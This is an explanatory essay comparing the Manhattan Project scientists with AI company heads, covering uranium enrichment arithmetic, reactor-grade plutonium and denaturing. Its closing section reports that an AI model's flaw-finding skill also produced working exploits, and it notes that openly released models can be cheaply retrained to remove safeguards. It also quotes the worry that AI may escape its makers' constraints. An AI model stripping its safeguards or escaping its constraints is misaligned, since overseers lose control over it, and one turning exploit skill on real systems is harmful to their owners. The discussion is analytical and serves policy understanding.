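# The atomic scientists as a precedent for AI leaders who warn of catastrophe and promise abundance: where the comparison fails

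## The atomic scientists' warnings and promises, and why AI leaders are compared with them

In the autumn of 1945, weeks after atomic bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, many of the researchers who had built them for the US Manhattan Project began to campaign in public. They told Americans that a war with such weapons could end civilisation and that only international control could prevent one. Some added that the same discovery, once controlled, would bring new sources of power and new tools for science and industry. Historians call these researchers and their allies the atomic scientists.

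The heads of the companies that build the most capable AI systems now make a similar pair of claims. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk, who founded xAI, have each warned that AI could wipe out humanity. Each has also promised abundance, with AI making goods, medicine and knowledge plentiful and cheap. People who write about AI often describe the physicists as these leaders' forerunners. The comparison implies that if physicists could sensibly warn of ruin and promise plenty at the same time, perhaps AI leaders can too, and perhaps the public should listen to them as it should have listened to the physicists. The strength of this argument depends first on what the physicists wrote, which was much more lopsided than the comparison suggests.

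The atomic scientists' warnings and promises both rest on one physical process. When a neutron strikes the nucleus of a uranium-235 atom, the nucleus can split into two lighter ones, a process called fission. This releases a great deal of energy and two or three neutrons, which can split further nuclei in a chain reaction. The reaction's behaviour depends on k, the average number of new fissions each fission causes. If k is below 1, the reaction dies out. In a reactor, operators hold k at 1, for instance by moving neutron-absorbing rods in and out, and the steady heat can boil water to drive a turbine. In a bomb, conventional explosives drive enough concentrated material together to push k well above 1. If k is 2, the number of fissions doubles at every step. Eighty doublings take about a millionth of a second and split some 2.4 × 10²⁴ nuclei, or roughly a kilogram of uranium, releasing about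 as much energy as 20,000 tons of TNT.

A reactor can run on uranium with a much lower share of uranium-235 than a bomb needs, so enrichment, which raises that share, mattered to every plan for control. But reactors also turn the more common isotope, uranium-238, into plutonium, which can fuel a bomb. The *General Summary* (1945), which closes the US government's published account of the project, reports that by the end of June 1945 the researchers had demonstrated a sustained chain reaction and established how to make one explode.

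### What the atomic scientists wrote

Their fullest early statement came five weeks before the first test explosion. In June 1945 seven members of the project's Chicago laboratory, chaired by the physicist James Franck, wrote a secret memorandum on how the bomb would affect world politics. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) considered the ways the United States might stay safe by itself and rejected each. Secrecy would fail within a few years because British, French and Soviet scientists already knew the basic physics. Cornering the world's uranium would fail because the Soviet Union covered a fifth of the earth's land and probably had its own ore. A larger stockpile would not help much, since an enemy who feared being outgunned might be more tempted to strike first. Science could offer no adequate defence, so protection had to come from agreement between nations. The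 committee urged the government to show the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island before deciding whether to use it on Japan.

The promise takes up one short paragraph. Once nations had made the use of nuclear weapons impossible, the committee wrote, the wartime plants and stocks of explosive material could be used for power production, large engineering works and the mass production of radioactive materials. The simplest method of control they could think of was to ration uranium ore so tightly that no country could make bombs. They conceded that this would also rule out nuclear power. They thought the loss bearable because enough uranium would remain to make radioactive materials for science and industry, which they considered the main benefits of the whole field. They also described a looser scheme, with unlimited production and exact accounting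 for every pound of uranium, which would require more trust. Their ranking of the benefits may surprise readers who associate the early atomic age with dreams of limitless electricity.

Five weeks later the physicist Leo Szilard, a member of the committee, wrote *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945) for himself and 69 colleagues at Chicago. They asked Harry Truman not to use atomic bombs unless he had published the surrender terms in detail and Japan had refused them. They expected later bombs to have almost unlimited destructive power, and warned that if rival powers held such bombs without control, cities everywhere would be in danger of sudden annihilation. The petition does not mention power stations or medicine.

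The public campaign began that autumn, when the War Department proposed a bill that the researchers believed would put their science under military control. *The Natural Business of a Scientist* (Drueding, 2004) describes the movement as mostly young working scientists. The men who had run the laboratories and now advised the government, among them J. Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Arthur Compton, stayed out of it. This already makes the movement an awkward comparison for the chief executives of AI companies.

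The Harvard Crimson's *Savants Seek International Atom Control* (1945) reported that 515 scientists at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had called for international control, dwelling on the consequences of an arms race. The founding aims of the new Federation of Atomic Scientists included making people realise the danger to civilisation and, as the Wanganui Chronicle's *Atomic Power* (1945) reported from New York, helping to bring about a world secure enough for the beneficial uses of atomic power to develop. Scientists at Oak Ridge, the project's site in Tennessee, combined the promise and the warning in one sentence of a statement dated 13 November 1945, quoted in Inkstick's *Manhattan Project Scientists Believed the Way We Get Out Alive Is World Government*: "Atomic power can make life immensely better, but it can also destroy it entirely". The rest of the passage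 is about the bomb, the lack of any defence against it, and the need for a control body above nations.

In 1946 the Federation published a book, *One World or None*, which sold a hundred thousand copies at a dollar each. It had 17 contributors, five of them Nobel laureates, and TIME's *World War III Preview* called it a calm, hair-raising warning. The physicist Philip Morrison described what a single small bomb would do to New York. The chemist Harold Urey expected Americans to lose their liberties to a military dictatorship long before any bombs fell, and Szilard proposed international inspection. Gale Young wrote about the future of nuclear power when the world had four reactors. Ivan Oelrich, who introduced a reissue in the Federation of American Scientists' *Revisiting One World or None* (2007), judged that Young's chapter gave few specifics but that its principles were still sound.

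The Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists, a fundraising body chaired by Albert Einstein, dropped the promise of benefits from atomic energy. In November 1946 it opened a million-dollar campaign to teach the public six statements, which Princeton Alumni Weekly printed in *Atomic Scientists and Albert Einstein* (1946). They said that bombs were now cheap to make, that there was no defence against them, that other nations could rediscover the American processes, that preparing for atomic war was futile, that a war would surely destroy civilisation, and that the only solution was international control and eventually the abolition of war. When Einstein (1947) wrote to ask for donations two months later, he compared the release of atomic energy to the discovery of fire, then immediately said there was no secret and no defence.

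### Who promised plenty

The large promises came mostly from people other than the scientists. The New Republic's *Nuclear Energy Post-Hiroshima* (1945) said that mastery of the atom might make it possible to abolish material want for everyone and for all time, but added that mechanical power was already commonplace and that one more source of it could not by itself remake the economy. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, had told advisers on 31 May 1945 that the project might mean the doom of civilisation or its perfection, according to the diary that Inkstick quotes. Nothing in the Franck Report pairs danger and promise so grandly. The American, British and Canadian leaders also paired the two in a joint declaration, which Addison cabled to the Australian prime minister in *Addison to Chifley* (1945). They conceded that there could be no adequate military defence, and spoke of a responsibility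 to turn the discoveries to the benefit of mankind. The New Republic's *Atoms Everybody* (1947) described the US Atomic Energy Commission as the country's biggest industrial enterprise. Lewis Strauss, the commission's chairman in 1954, supplied the well-known phrase about electricity "too cheap to meter".

Oppenheimer, the best-known of the atomic scientists, tried to lower expectations for the peaceful uses of atomic energy. In his lecture *Functions of the International Agency in Research and Development* (1947), he called these uses vague, conjectural and in some cases remote compared with the very immediate use in weapons. He thought any forecast of them was misleading unless the speaker also admitted that nobody knew what the research would yield.

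Warnings and promises did appear together in 1945, sometimes in a single sentence. But the people who warned most insistently promised rather little, and it was largely editors and officials who promised a world without want. Today the same AI leaders make both the warnings and the promises.

### The same pair from AI companies

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority on the same level as pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed it, as Pillay recounts in *The ‘Oppenheimer Moment’ That Looms Over Today’s AI Leaders* (2025). The reference to nuclear war is enough to invite comparison with the atomic scientists.

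Amodei has developed both the promise and the warning at greatest length, in two essays. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he predicted that AI could compress fifty to a hundred years of progress in biology into five or ten, and also discussed neuroscience, poverty, peace and the meaning of work. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he warned that humanity was about to receive almost unimaginable power, and that it was deeply unclear whether its institutions were mature enough to use it. He thought the world was considerably closer to real danger than it had been in 2023.

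In his 2026 essay, Amodei repeats word for word his 2024 definition of "powerful AI" as a model that outdoes Nobel laureates in most fields, works on its own for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. So he fears the same system that he hopes will cure diseases. This matters for the comparison because Franck's committee could at least imagine a world with the radioactive materials but without the bomb plants.

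The other three have made similar warnings and promises, though in scattered remarks. Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence; in a 2024 essay, *The Intelligence Age*, he expected it to bring massive prosperity. Musk put the chance of human "annihilation" at 20 per cent in February 2025, and in 2023 he told the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, that AI would bring a "universal high income". Hassabis signed the extinction statement and has spoken of "radical abundance" and of a possible end to disease within a decade or so. He also expects AI's effect on society to resemble that of fire or electricity. Einstein used a similar image in 1947, but to frighten people.

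The atomic scientists and AI leaders also ask for different things. The Oak Ridge scientists wanted a control body with authority above that of nations, and many in the movement wanted a world government. Amodei asks for voluntary steps by companies and for laws that impose the least burden necessary, while researchers study whether the evidence supports stronger ones. These requests may seem small to a reader who takes the extinction statement at face value, though he thinks there is a decent chance that much more significant action will one day be warranted.

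### Promises with a condition attached

The Franck committee and the Federation both made their promises of plenty conditional. The Franck committee placed peaceful uses after a ban on the weapons ("once this is achieved"), and the Federation's aims put world security first and the benefits within it. In *Atomic Explosives*, Oppenheimer (1946) explained why safety and benefits could not simply be pursued separately. A ban on national atomic work would have to be strict to inspire confidence, but a ban that strict would close the field to any nation that wanted its benefits. Safety and benefits therefore had to come from one arrangement, which to most of the movement meant international control.

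Like the atomic scientists, Amodei promises plenty if we control the technology and warns of ruin if we do not. He describes *Machines of Loving Grace* as the dream of a civilisation "where the risks had been addressed", so the cures and growth he promises depend on first making AI safe.

The physicists said plainly that they could not meet the condition themselves. Governments had to provide protection, and scientists could only explain why. AI leaders, by contrast, say government action is required, but much of the condition is technical work that falls to their own companies, which have to build systems that stay under control. When they say that abundance will follow if AI is made safe, they are partly forecasting their own companies' performance.

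The United Nations talks on control deadlocked within a few years, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. Reactors spread before the physicists' condition of safeguards was met. By The New Republic's later count, they supplied about a fifth of American electricity, but the benefits fell far short of abolishing want.

### Four conclusions drawn from the precedent

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, searched databases and the web and selected 43 works that draw lessons for AI policy from a nuclear case or theory. She sorted them by problem: the early governance of a transformative technology, security strategy, international institutions, and domestic safety rules. None of these categories covers whether the people who issue the warnings are sincere or well informed, though in public debate the physicists' example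 seems to settle those questions. The comparison can be taken to support four conclusions: that the pairing of warning and promise is consistent, that it is sincere, that the warnings deserve belief, and that nuclear-style remedies fit AI. Only the last has advocates who argue it at length from the nuclear case. The other three are reconstructions from shorter remarks.

The case for consistency starts from a premise that Hatz finds throughout the literature, that both technologies can do vast good and great harm. On this argument, if nobody accused the Oak Ridge scientists of contradicting themselves, nobody should accuse Amodei, who presents his own essays as two parts of one view. The warning and the promise are logically consistent because they concern different outcomes. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, instead questions how likely the good outcome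 is. She told Pillay that she found it odd for leaders to think AI brilliant enough to solve the world's problems in ways nobody had thought of, but not brilliant enough to escape the constraints they put on it. AI may get harder to constrain as its promise grows, whereas the reactor's usefulness did not make the bomb harder to restrain in quite that way.

One argument for sincerity is that people who raise the alarm about their own creation gain nothing by it, so they must mean it. This holds up fairly well for the physicists. The army kept lists that graded the signers of Szilard's petition as "Important" or "Not Important" and recorded when they left the project. Gene Dannen, who published the lists' contents, thinks officials probably used them for retaliation. The nearest thing to this claim about AI leaders comes from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns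 on AI risk. He told Pillay that some chief executives were living through an "Oppenheimer moment", the point at which builders realise that they are losing control of what they built. Tegmark thinks the feeling is real, though in the same interview he worries about their wishful thinking. Helen Toner of Georgetown University sees a frequent disconnect between the idealism of AI leaders' public statements and the business logic of their decisions, which is a reason to doubt that their warnings must be sincere. Company heads who give warnings also face different risks from those a junior chemist in Chicago faced.

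Whether the warnings deserve belief depends partly on track record, and the physicists' record is good on technical matters. Franck's committee estimated that other nations would need three or four years to overcome the American head start. General Leslie Groves, who had commanded the project, told a Senate committee that the Russians would need 20 to 60 years. TIME reported that the chemist Irving Langmuir scoffed at that figure in *One World or None* and thought three might be enough. The Soviet Union took four. The physicists' political forecasts were less accurate. Oelrich points out that none of the book's contributors foresaw a Cold War between two blocs, and that the world government they thought indispensable has not proved necessary so far. Several of the works in Hatz's review, including studies by Katja Grace and Toby Ord, go back to the years before Hiroshima because scientists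 then, like AI researchers now, were arguing about a danger nobody had yet seen. But these works look for policy lessons, such as whether secrecy could have worked. It is readers who infer that Altman should be believed because the physicists were right. That inference would require AI leaders to understand their subject about as well as the physicists understood theirs, and a chain reaction was far better understood in 1945 than a large AI model is today.

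Some AI leaders openly support nuclear-style remedies for AI. In 2023, Altman and two OpenAI colleagues called for an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN organisation that inspects nuclear sites. Hassabis has suggested institutions modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. Other proposals in Hatz's review would restrict advanced chips as treaties restrict uranium, or adapt mutually assured destruction by threatening to sabotage any rival's attempt to build superintelligence. Critics reply that software leaves little to inspect, that private firms rather than governments lead the field, and that no disaster like Hiroshima has brought nations to agree on the danger.

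Hatz thinks that much of this criticism misses what the analogy is for. Her central finding is that writers use the nuclear case in ways that need no close resemblance. They take from it a vocabulary for rivalry and deterrence. They learn from plans that failed, such as the American proposal of 1946 for international control, which the Soviet Union saw as an attempt to lock in American dominance. They also use it to make bold schemes discussable, because governments once discussed bolder ones. This defence is persuasive for policy, where the differences between the two cases can themselves be useful, for example by showing that an inspection agency would not work for AI. It does not, however, justify judgements about people. Nobody can infer that a chief executive is sincere, or that his forecast is sound, from the conduct of a physicist whose motives and knowledge were unlike his. Each of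 those conclusions requires a close resemblance in the respects relevant to it.

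## Uranium enrichment and the 1946 plan to make nuclear fuel useless for bombs

AI leaders expect the same technology to produce both cures and catastrophe. Atomic energy looks easier to divide, because a power station is plainly different from a bomb. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, argue on this ground that nuclear technology has "hard lines between peaceful and military use" and that AI does not. A country can run power stations without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium from used fuel, two processes they describe as necessary only for making bombs. But an AI model that helps scientists make new drugs could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin, and it has no separate part or setting that a government could ban.

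Klyman and Piliero treat nuclear power and nuclear bombs as two technologies, which would explain how the physicists could easily promise one and warn of the other. The distinction fits the finished machines well but the materials much less well, as US government advisers wrote in 1946.

### Why a reactor cannot explode like a bomb

*Trick Question* (Physicians for Social Responsibility Arizona, 2023) explains the difference between a reactor and a bomb, which Richard Rhodes, the historian of the bomb, complained that an earlier column had left unclear. Fuel for a power reactor is often only about 5 per cent uranium-235, compared with 90 per cent in a weapon. A reactor also cannot squeeze its fuel together fast enough for a nuclear explosion, so even the naval and university reactors that run on highly enriched uranium would be very unlikely to produce one.

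The low enrichment matters because the rest of the fuel is uranium-238, which usually absorbs the fast neutrons released by fission without splitting. The physicist John Holdren explains in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs* (May 2026) that most reactors surround the fuel with ordinary water to slow the neutrons, because slow neutrons split uranium-235 readily enough to keep the reaction going. A bomb relies entirely on fast neutrons. Holdren puts the minimum enrichment at which uranium could explode, even in theory, at about 20 per cent uranium-235, and thinks a bomb of that material would be hardly practical because it would need so much of it. A power reactor can still overheat and release radioactive material, but it cannot explode as the Hiroshima bomb did.

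The same enrichment plant can make fuel for both reactors and bombs, which weakens the idea that they are separate technologies. The US Department of Energy tells the public that reactors and bombs differ in every aspect of their design and use different fuel. The fuel that operators load into a reactor does differ from bomb fuel.

### How much of the work a power station's fuel has already absorbed

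Most enrichment plants now use centrifuges. A centrifuge spins a uranium gas so fast that the slightly heavier molecules containing uranium-238 drift outwards, leaving the gas near the centre a little richer in uranium-235. One machine enriches the gas only slightly, so operators connect hundreds or thousands in a chain. The same kind of machine can enrich uranium to 4 per cent uranium-235 or to 90 per cent.

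Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units, and MIT's *Additional Note on Uranium Enrichment and Separative Work* (2001) sets out the calculation. A plant takes in F kilograms of feed with a uranium-235 share of f. It produces P kilograms of product with a share of p and leaves T kilograms of depleted waste, called tails, with a share of t. Total uranium and uranium-235 are both conserved, so F = P + T and F·f = P·p + T·t. Together these give F/P = (p − t)/(f − t).

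The work then depends on a function that scores how well sorted a quantity of uranium is:

V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x/(1 − x))

The score is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and rises as the mixture approaches either pure form. The work is the total score of what comes out minus the score of what went in:

work = P·V(p) + T·V(t) − F·V(f)

This quantity is proportional to the energy and capital the job requires, so it is a fair guide to how hard the job is.

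Suppose a plant starts with natural uranium, which is 0.711 per cent uranium-235, and leaves tails at 0.3 per cent. To make one kilogram of uranium enriched to 90 per cent, it needs (0.9 − 0.003)/(0.00711 − 0.003), or about 218 kilograms of natural uranium, and it leaves about 217 kilograms of tails. V is 1.758 for the product, 5.771 for the tails and 4.869 for the feed, so the work is 1.758 + 217.2 × 5.771 − 218.2 × 4.869, or about 193 units.

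If the plant stops at 4 per cent to make reactor fuel, each kilogram of fuel takes 5.28 units. Making the same kilogram at 90 per cent from this fuel would require 24.2 kilograms of it, which the plant would already have used about 128 units (24.2 × 5.28) to produce.

| Stage | Uranium in | Uranium out | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium to 4% reactor fuel | 218 kg | 24.2 kg | 128 units |
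| 4% reactor fuel to 90% | 24.2 kg | 1 kg | 65 units |
| Whole route | 218 kg | 1 kg | 193 units |

So enriching uranium to 4 per cent uranium-235 takes two-thirds of the work needed to reach 90 per cent. The work depends on how many kilograms the plant has to sort, and by the time the uranium reaches 4 per cent, the plant has removed 194 of the original 218 kilograms, leaving only 24.

Using slightly different figures, 5 per cent fuel and a 93 per cent product, Holdren arrives at 71 per cent. He also calculates that a large reactor of 1,000 megawatts needs about 20,000 kilograms of fuel a year, which would take about 2,900 modern centrifuges to enrich. The same centrifuges could instead enrich enough uranium for 15 to 30 bombs a year. Iran had reportedly accumulated 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent before American strikes on its plants in June 2025. By Holdren's figures,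 that uranium was 97 per cent of the way to weapon grade.

Klyman and Piliero are nearly right that enrichment to bomb grade has no peaceful purpose, with naval and research reactors as the exceptions. But a country that enriches uranium for its own power stations has a plant that could also enrich it to bomb grade. They point out that the United States has arrangements with nearly 50 countries that receive reactor fuel and agree not to enrich uranium themselves. These arrangements depend on that promise, backed by control over who owns the centrifuges.

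### Plutonium from ordinary power stations

A country can get bomb material from a reactor without any further enrichment. When uranium-238 absorbs a neutron, it becomes uranium-239, which turns into plutonium-239 over the following hours and days. This happens even if the operator only wants electricity. Some of the plutonium splits and adds to the reactor's heat. The rest stays in the used fuel, and a reprocessing plant can separate it chemically.

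The Canadian Coalition for Nuclear Responsibility's *Findings on Plutonium* reports that a 1,000-megawatt reactor of the common type produces 200 to 300 kilograms of plutonium a year. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) treats 8 kilograms as a "significant quantity", so one such reactor makes 25 to 37 significant quantities a year. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, warns that this figure is not the minimum a bomb requires. The agency defines it as the approximate amount from which it cannot rule out that a nuclear explosive could be made, allowing for losses in manufacture. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms, which would double the count.

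Used fuel is dangerously radioactive, and Holdren considers reprocessing more demanding than enrichment and harder to conceal. These obstacles give the claim of a hard line some support. But reprocessing does have a civilian use, contrary to what Klyman and Piliero write, because some countries recycle the plutonium as reactor fuel. In his foreword to Jones's *Reactor-Grade Plutonium and Nuclear Weapons* (2018), Olli Heinonen, who once ran the IAEA's inspections, cites a January 2017 estimate of 290 tons of separated plutonium in civilian hands, against 230 tons in military stocks. Jones thinks recycling is highly uneconomical. If so, countries could give it up at little cost, which is a better argument for drawing a hard line than the claim that one already exists.

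### The hope of spoiling the fuel

In January 1946 the US Secretary of State, James Byrnes, set up a committee under Dean Acheson to study the control of atomic energy. It engaged five consultants, led by David Lilienthal, who ran the public power system of the Tennessee valley. Oppenheimer was the only nuclear physicist among them, and the other three were executives from Monsanto, General Electric and the New Jersey telephone company. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, better known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) wrote that atomic energy for peace and atomic energy for bombs are "in much of their course interchangeable and interdependent".

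The Acheson-Lilienthal report concluded that a treaty against making bombs would not be enough if nations kept their own plants, because nobody could be sure that a reactor producing heat would not later supply material for a weapon. It estimated that a single enrichment plant of the wartime kind would need 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as instruments, and it predicted that the work would be too dreary to attract good inspectors.

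The consultants proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority, rather than nations, carry out the dangerous steps. It would own the uranium mines, run the enrichment plants and operate the reactors that made plutonium. Inspectors would not have to guess what a mine was for, because any mine outside the Authority's control would be a violation. Nations and private companies could do everything else under licence.

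How much "everything else" would include depended largely on denaturing. The idea was to mix uranium-235 or plutonium with another isotope of the same element, which would spoil it for explosives but leave it just as good for generating power. Ordinary chemistry cannot separate isotopes of the same element, so a government that seized the fuel could not easily remove the added isotope. The consultants thought countries could safely run power reactors of up to a million kilowatts on denatured fuel under modest supervision. A government that diverted the fuel from one of these reactors might need two or three years to turn it into a small number of bombs.

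The consultants did not disclose which isotopes they had in mind. Time magazine called the passage on denaturing the "heart & soul" of the plan and said only a handful of insiders knew how it was done.

The consultants estimated that for every kilowatt from a safe reactor, the Authority would have to generate about one kilowatt in a dangerous reactor, because the dangerous reactors would produce the fuel for the safe ones. They also warned that better methods might one day make denatured material explode, and that the line between safe and dangerous activities "will not stay fixed".

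The newspapers took less notice of the warnings. On 9 April, twelve days after the report came out, the State Department (1946) released a partial correction from twelve Manhattan Project scientists whom General Groves had called together. They included Oppenheimer, Hans Bethe and Glenn Seaborg, a discoverer of plutonium. The scientists wrote that denaturing alone could not provide adequate safety. A government would need one to three years to build a plant that removed the added isotope and to process enough material for a significant number of bombs, or only months if it already had such a plant. Some denatured materials could also still make a weapon, though a much weaker one. The scientists still expected denaturing to help as part of the larger plan.

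### What became of denaturing

For uranium, the added isotope is uranium-238, and removing it is enrichment. The worked example therefore shows how much work it takes to undo denaturing, and for fuel enriched to 4 per cent it is only a third of the work needed when starting from natural uranium. Denaturing uranium does delay bomb-making while the other side has no enrichment plant.

The hope of making plutonium useless for bombs came from a wartime setback. Reactors that make plutonium-239 inevitably make some plutonium-240, which splits spontaneously and gives off neutrons. These can start the chain reaction too early, so that the bomb blows itself apart with only part of its intended force. In July 1944 this problem forced Los Alamos to abandon the simpler of its two plutonium bomb designs. Jones, who has worked on the subject for most of his career, traces the idea of denatured plutonium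 to this episode. The reasoning was that if a little plutonium-240 had nearly stopped the bomb's designers, a larger share might stop anyone else. But the designers had got around the problem within about a year, in the bomb that destroyed Nagasaki.

The US government had direct evidence against the idea by 1962, when it exploded a device made with plutonium of the grade that power reactors produce. The Department of Energy's *Additional Information Concerning Underground Nuclear Weapon Test of Reactor-Grade Plutonium* reports that the test was successful and yielded less than 20 kilotons. The government kept this secret until July 1977. In the meantime, the United States published much of the chemistry of reprocessing, and France and West Germany agreed to sell reprocessing plants to Pakistan and Brazil. The Germans defended their sale by claiming that bomb plutonium could contain no more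 than 2 per cent plutonium-240, a limit that American weapons had exceeded since 1949.

The secret came out after a research team under Albert Wohlstetter, to which Jones belonged, found two declassified memos from 1945 in an archive in September 1976. One memo put the smallest possible yield of the Nagasaki bomb, if it went off too early, at about a kiloton, which is small beside Hiroshima's 16 kilotons but enough to devastate part of a city. Officials first tried to make the memos secret again. When that failed, they sent two weapons scientists to give briefings before Wohlstetter could publish. One of them, Robert Selden, told his audiences that the concept of denatured plutonium was fallacious, and that a high share of plutonium-240 was "a complication, but not a preventative". President Carter later ended reprocessing in the United States, and neither the Pakistani nor the Brazilian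 plant sale was completed.

Parts of the nuclear industry still dispute this. Bruno Pellaud, a former deputy head of the IAEA, argued in 2002 that inspectors could relax their rules for plutonium rich in plutonium-240. He said the material in the 1962 test had contained only 12 per cent of it, which would make the test a poor guide to power-station plutonium. Jones puts the share at 20 to 23 per cent, and his argument has other support. The US National Academy of Sciences concluded in 1994 that even a Nagasaki-type bomb made with reactor-grade plutonium would yield at least one or a few kilotons, and that better designs could yield more. The IAEA, after consulting nuclear-armed states, has declined to treat reactor-grade plutonium more leniently.

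The industry's case holds up only in that a government with a free choice would prefer purer material. Jones agrees, but argues that a government with only power-station plutonium may have to choose between using that and having no bomb. In 1993 a British minister, Lady Chalker, told the House of Lords that such plutonium was "not suitable" for weapons. The Foreign Office withdrew the statement ten days later and explained that she had been improvising.

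A dispute over reactor fuel has since reopened the 1946 question of which uranium is useless for bombs. Many small reactor designs call for fuel of between 10 and 20 per cent uranium-235, which the IAEA classes as low-enriched because it is below 20. In June 2024 five researchers, including the physicist Richard Garwin, argued in the journal Science that this fuel could go directly into a weapon, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Analysis Published in Science Finds High Assay Low-Enriched Uranium Fuel* (2024). The American Nuclear Society published a rebuttal that September. The NNSA, the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons, said both sides wanted it to assess the risk. In January 2025 it was finalising plans for a study by the National Academies, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *NNSA to ask for risk assessment of weapons usability* (2025).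 Even if the critics are wrong about direct use, the separative-work formula shows that uranium just below 20 per cent has already undergone about nine-tenths of the enrichment work needed to reach 90 per cent.

### India's test with a reactor given for peace

India exploded its first nuclear device on 18 May 1974 with plutonium from CIRUS, a research reactor supplied by Canada that used American heavy water. Abraham and Ramana quote India's pledge to Canada that the reactor and its products would serve "peaceful purposes only". India had made a similar promise about the heavy water in 1956, according to *Indian Nuclear Explosion* (Schneider 1974), a cable that a State Department official sent on the day of the test.

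India did not admit to breaking either promise. It called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion, and documents published by the National Security Archive show that it had long insisted peaceful purposes included explosives. The State Department had told India in 1970 that nobody could distinguish such an explosion from a weapons test. A promise of peaceful use fails when the two sides disagree about what counts as peaceful, and the safeguards on CIRUS were too weak to prevent the disputed use.

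Canada had nonetheless noticed that India had stopped releasing figures on its plutonium production. The National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011) reproduces a March 1972 cable in which Canadian officials told American diplomats that this had happened about 18 months earlier. Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau responded by warning the Indian government not to use Canadian plutonium in any nuclear device. In January 1972, American analysts had estimated that India could make 20 to 30 weapons. They knew roughly how much material India could produce but not what it intended. In August they put the odds that it had decided to test at about even. The test still surprised Washington. Afterwards Canada stopped supplying fuel and equipment, and the Soviet Union replaced it as supplier.

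CIRUS is not an ordinary power station, and a defender of the hard line could fairly say that the world has since become stricter about such reactors. The American arrangements that Klyman and Piliero describe exclude heavy-water reactors as well as enrichment, but they exclude the reactors because engineers can get bomb material from a reactor built for research or electricity.

### What inspectors could count

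Electricity and bombs were separable products of atomic energy, and a city could have nuclear power without any risk that its power station would explode like a bomb. The fuel supply was only partly separable, because enrichment plants and used fuel gave a government a good share of what it needed for weapons. Denaturing the fuel could delay a weapons program but not stop it. Moving from civil to military use would take months or years of work, and other countries had to watch for it.

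Inspectors could keep watch because uranium and plutonium are physical materials, and a plant must account for the kilograms it takes in. The IAEA uses its "significant quantities" to decide how often inspectors should visit, so that nobody can divert that much between visits. Moore notes that if the agency halved its figure for plutonium to 4 kilograms, it would have to inspect about twice as often, which its budget could hardly cover. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* repeats a proposal from critics to go further and cut the thresholds for plutonium and highly enriched uranium by a factor of about eight.

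Counting has other weaknesses. In 1972 Canada's Atomic Energy Control Board thought that India could easily divert enough material for the core of a first device and pass it off as scrap or processing losses. Heinonen, in his foreword to Jones, expects inspectors to detect the sudden removal of a significant amount of used fuel from monitored stocks, but doubts that they would find a secret plant without help from national intelligence services. A government can also keep its material and withdraw from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which obliges most countries to accept inspections. North Korea did so and tested a bomb three years later.

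These failures happened in a system that at least had a physical material to measure. The nearest equivalent Klyman and Piliero find in AI is the stock of advanced chips needed to train the largest models, which governments could in principle track. But a finished model is a file. Once a company has released it openly, anyone can copy it without diminishing the original, and cheaply retrain it to remove its safeguards. Some developers have instead tried something closer to denaturing, by keeping dangerous material out of a model's training data.

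## Claude Mythos, Claude Fable and Kimi K3.1 Pro: can the dangerous abilities be separated out?

A government that wants to turn reactor fuel into bomb material needs months of further work, which other countries can watch for. In 2026 Anthropic and the Chinese company Moonshot AI each tried to create a similar gap between ordinary and dangerous uses of AI by releasing powerful general models while holding back some of the models' ability to break into computers.

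Anthropic and Moonshot used different methods because their models run in different places. A trained model is a file of many numbers, called weights. Anthropic keeps its weights on servers it controls, so it could leave the hacking ability in the model and put a filter between the model and the public. Moonshot publishes its weights for anyone to download, so it had to try to keep the ability out of the weights themselves. Both companies released figures, so their attempts are better evidence on whether dangerous abilities can be separated out than most of the general arguments about AI and the atom.

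### One skill for repair and attack

A security flaw in software usually comes from a false assumption. For example, a programmer may assume that a number will never exceed some limit, and someone who sends a larger one can crash the program or, in the worst cases, take over the machine. An engineer repairing the flaw and an attacker exploiting it both have to read the code closely, notice the assumption and confirm by testing that violating it does harm. Their work differs only at the end, when the engineer corrects the code and the attacker builds an exploit, a working break-in. Even these last steps can overlap, because an engineer may need to show that a flaw is exploitable before anyone treats it as urgent.

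Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company's new model, Claude Mythos Preview, found thousands of serious flaws in real software that the developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years and would have let an attacker remotely crash any machine running it. The developers have since fixed it, but a criminal with the same model could have found the flaw and kept it secret.

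Anthropic did not set out to make Claude Mythos Preview good at hacking. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that the ability emerged from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently, and that the improvements that helped the model repair flaws also helped it exploit them. Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, was good at finding and fixing flaws but almost always failed to exploit them. Given flaws already found in the Firefox browser, Opus 4.6 produced working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times.

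So for a short while the models could make repairs but not carry out attacks, only because they were not yet good enough. Enriching reactor fuel to bomb grade takes separate work, which a government can decline to do, whereas Anthropic had no separate stage to leave out.

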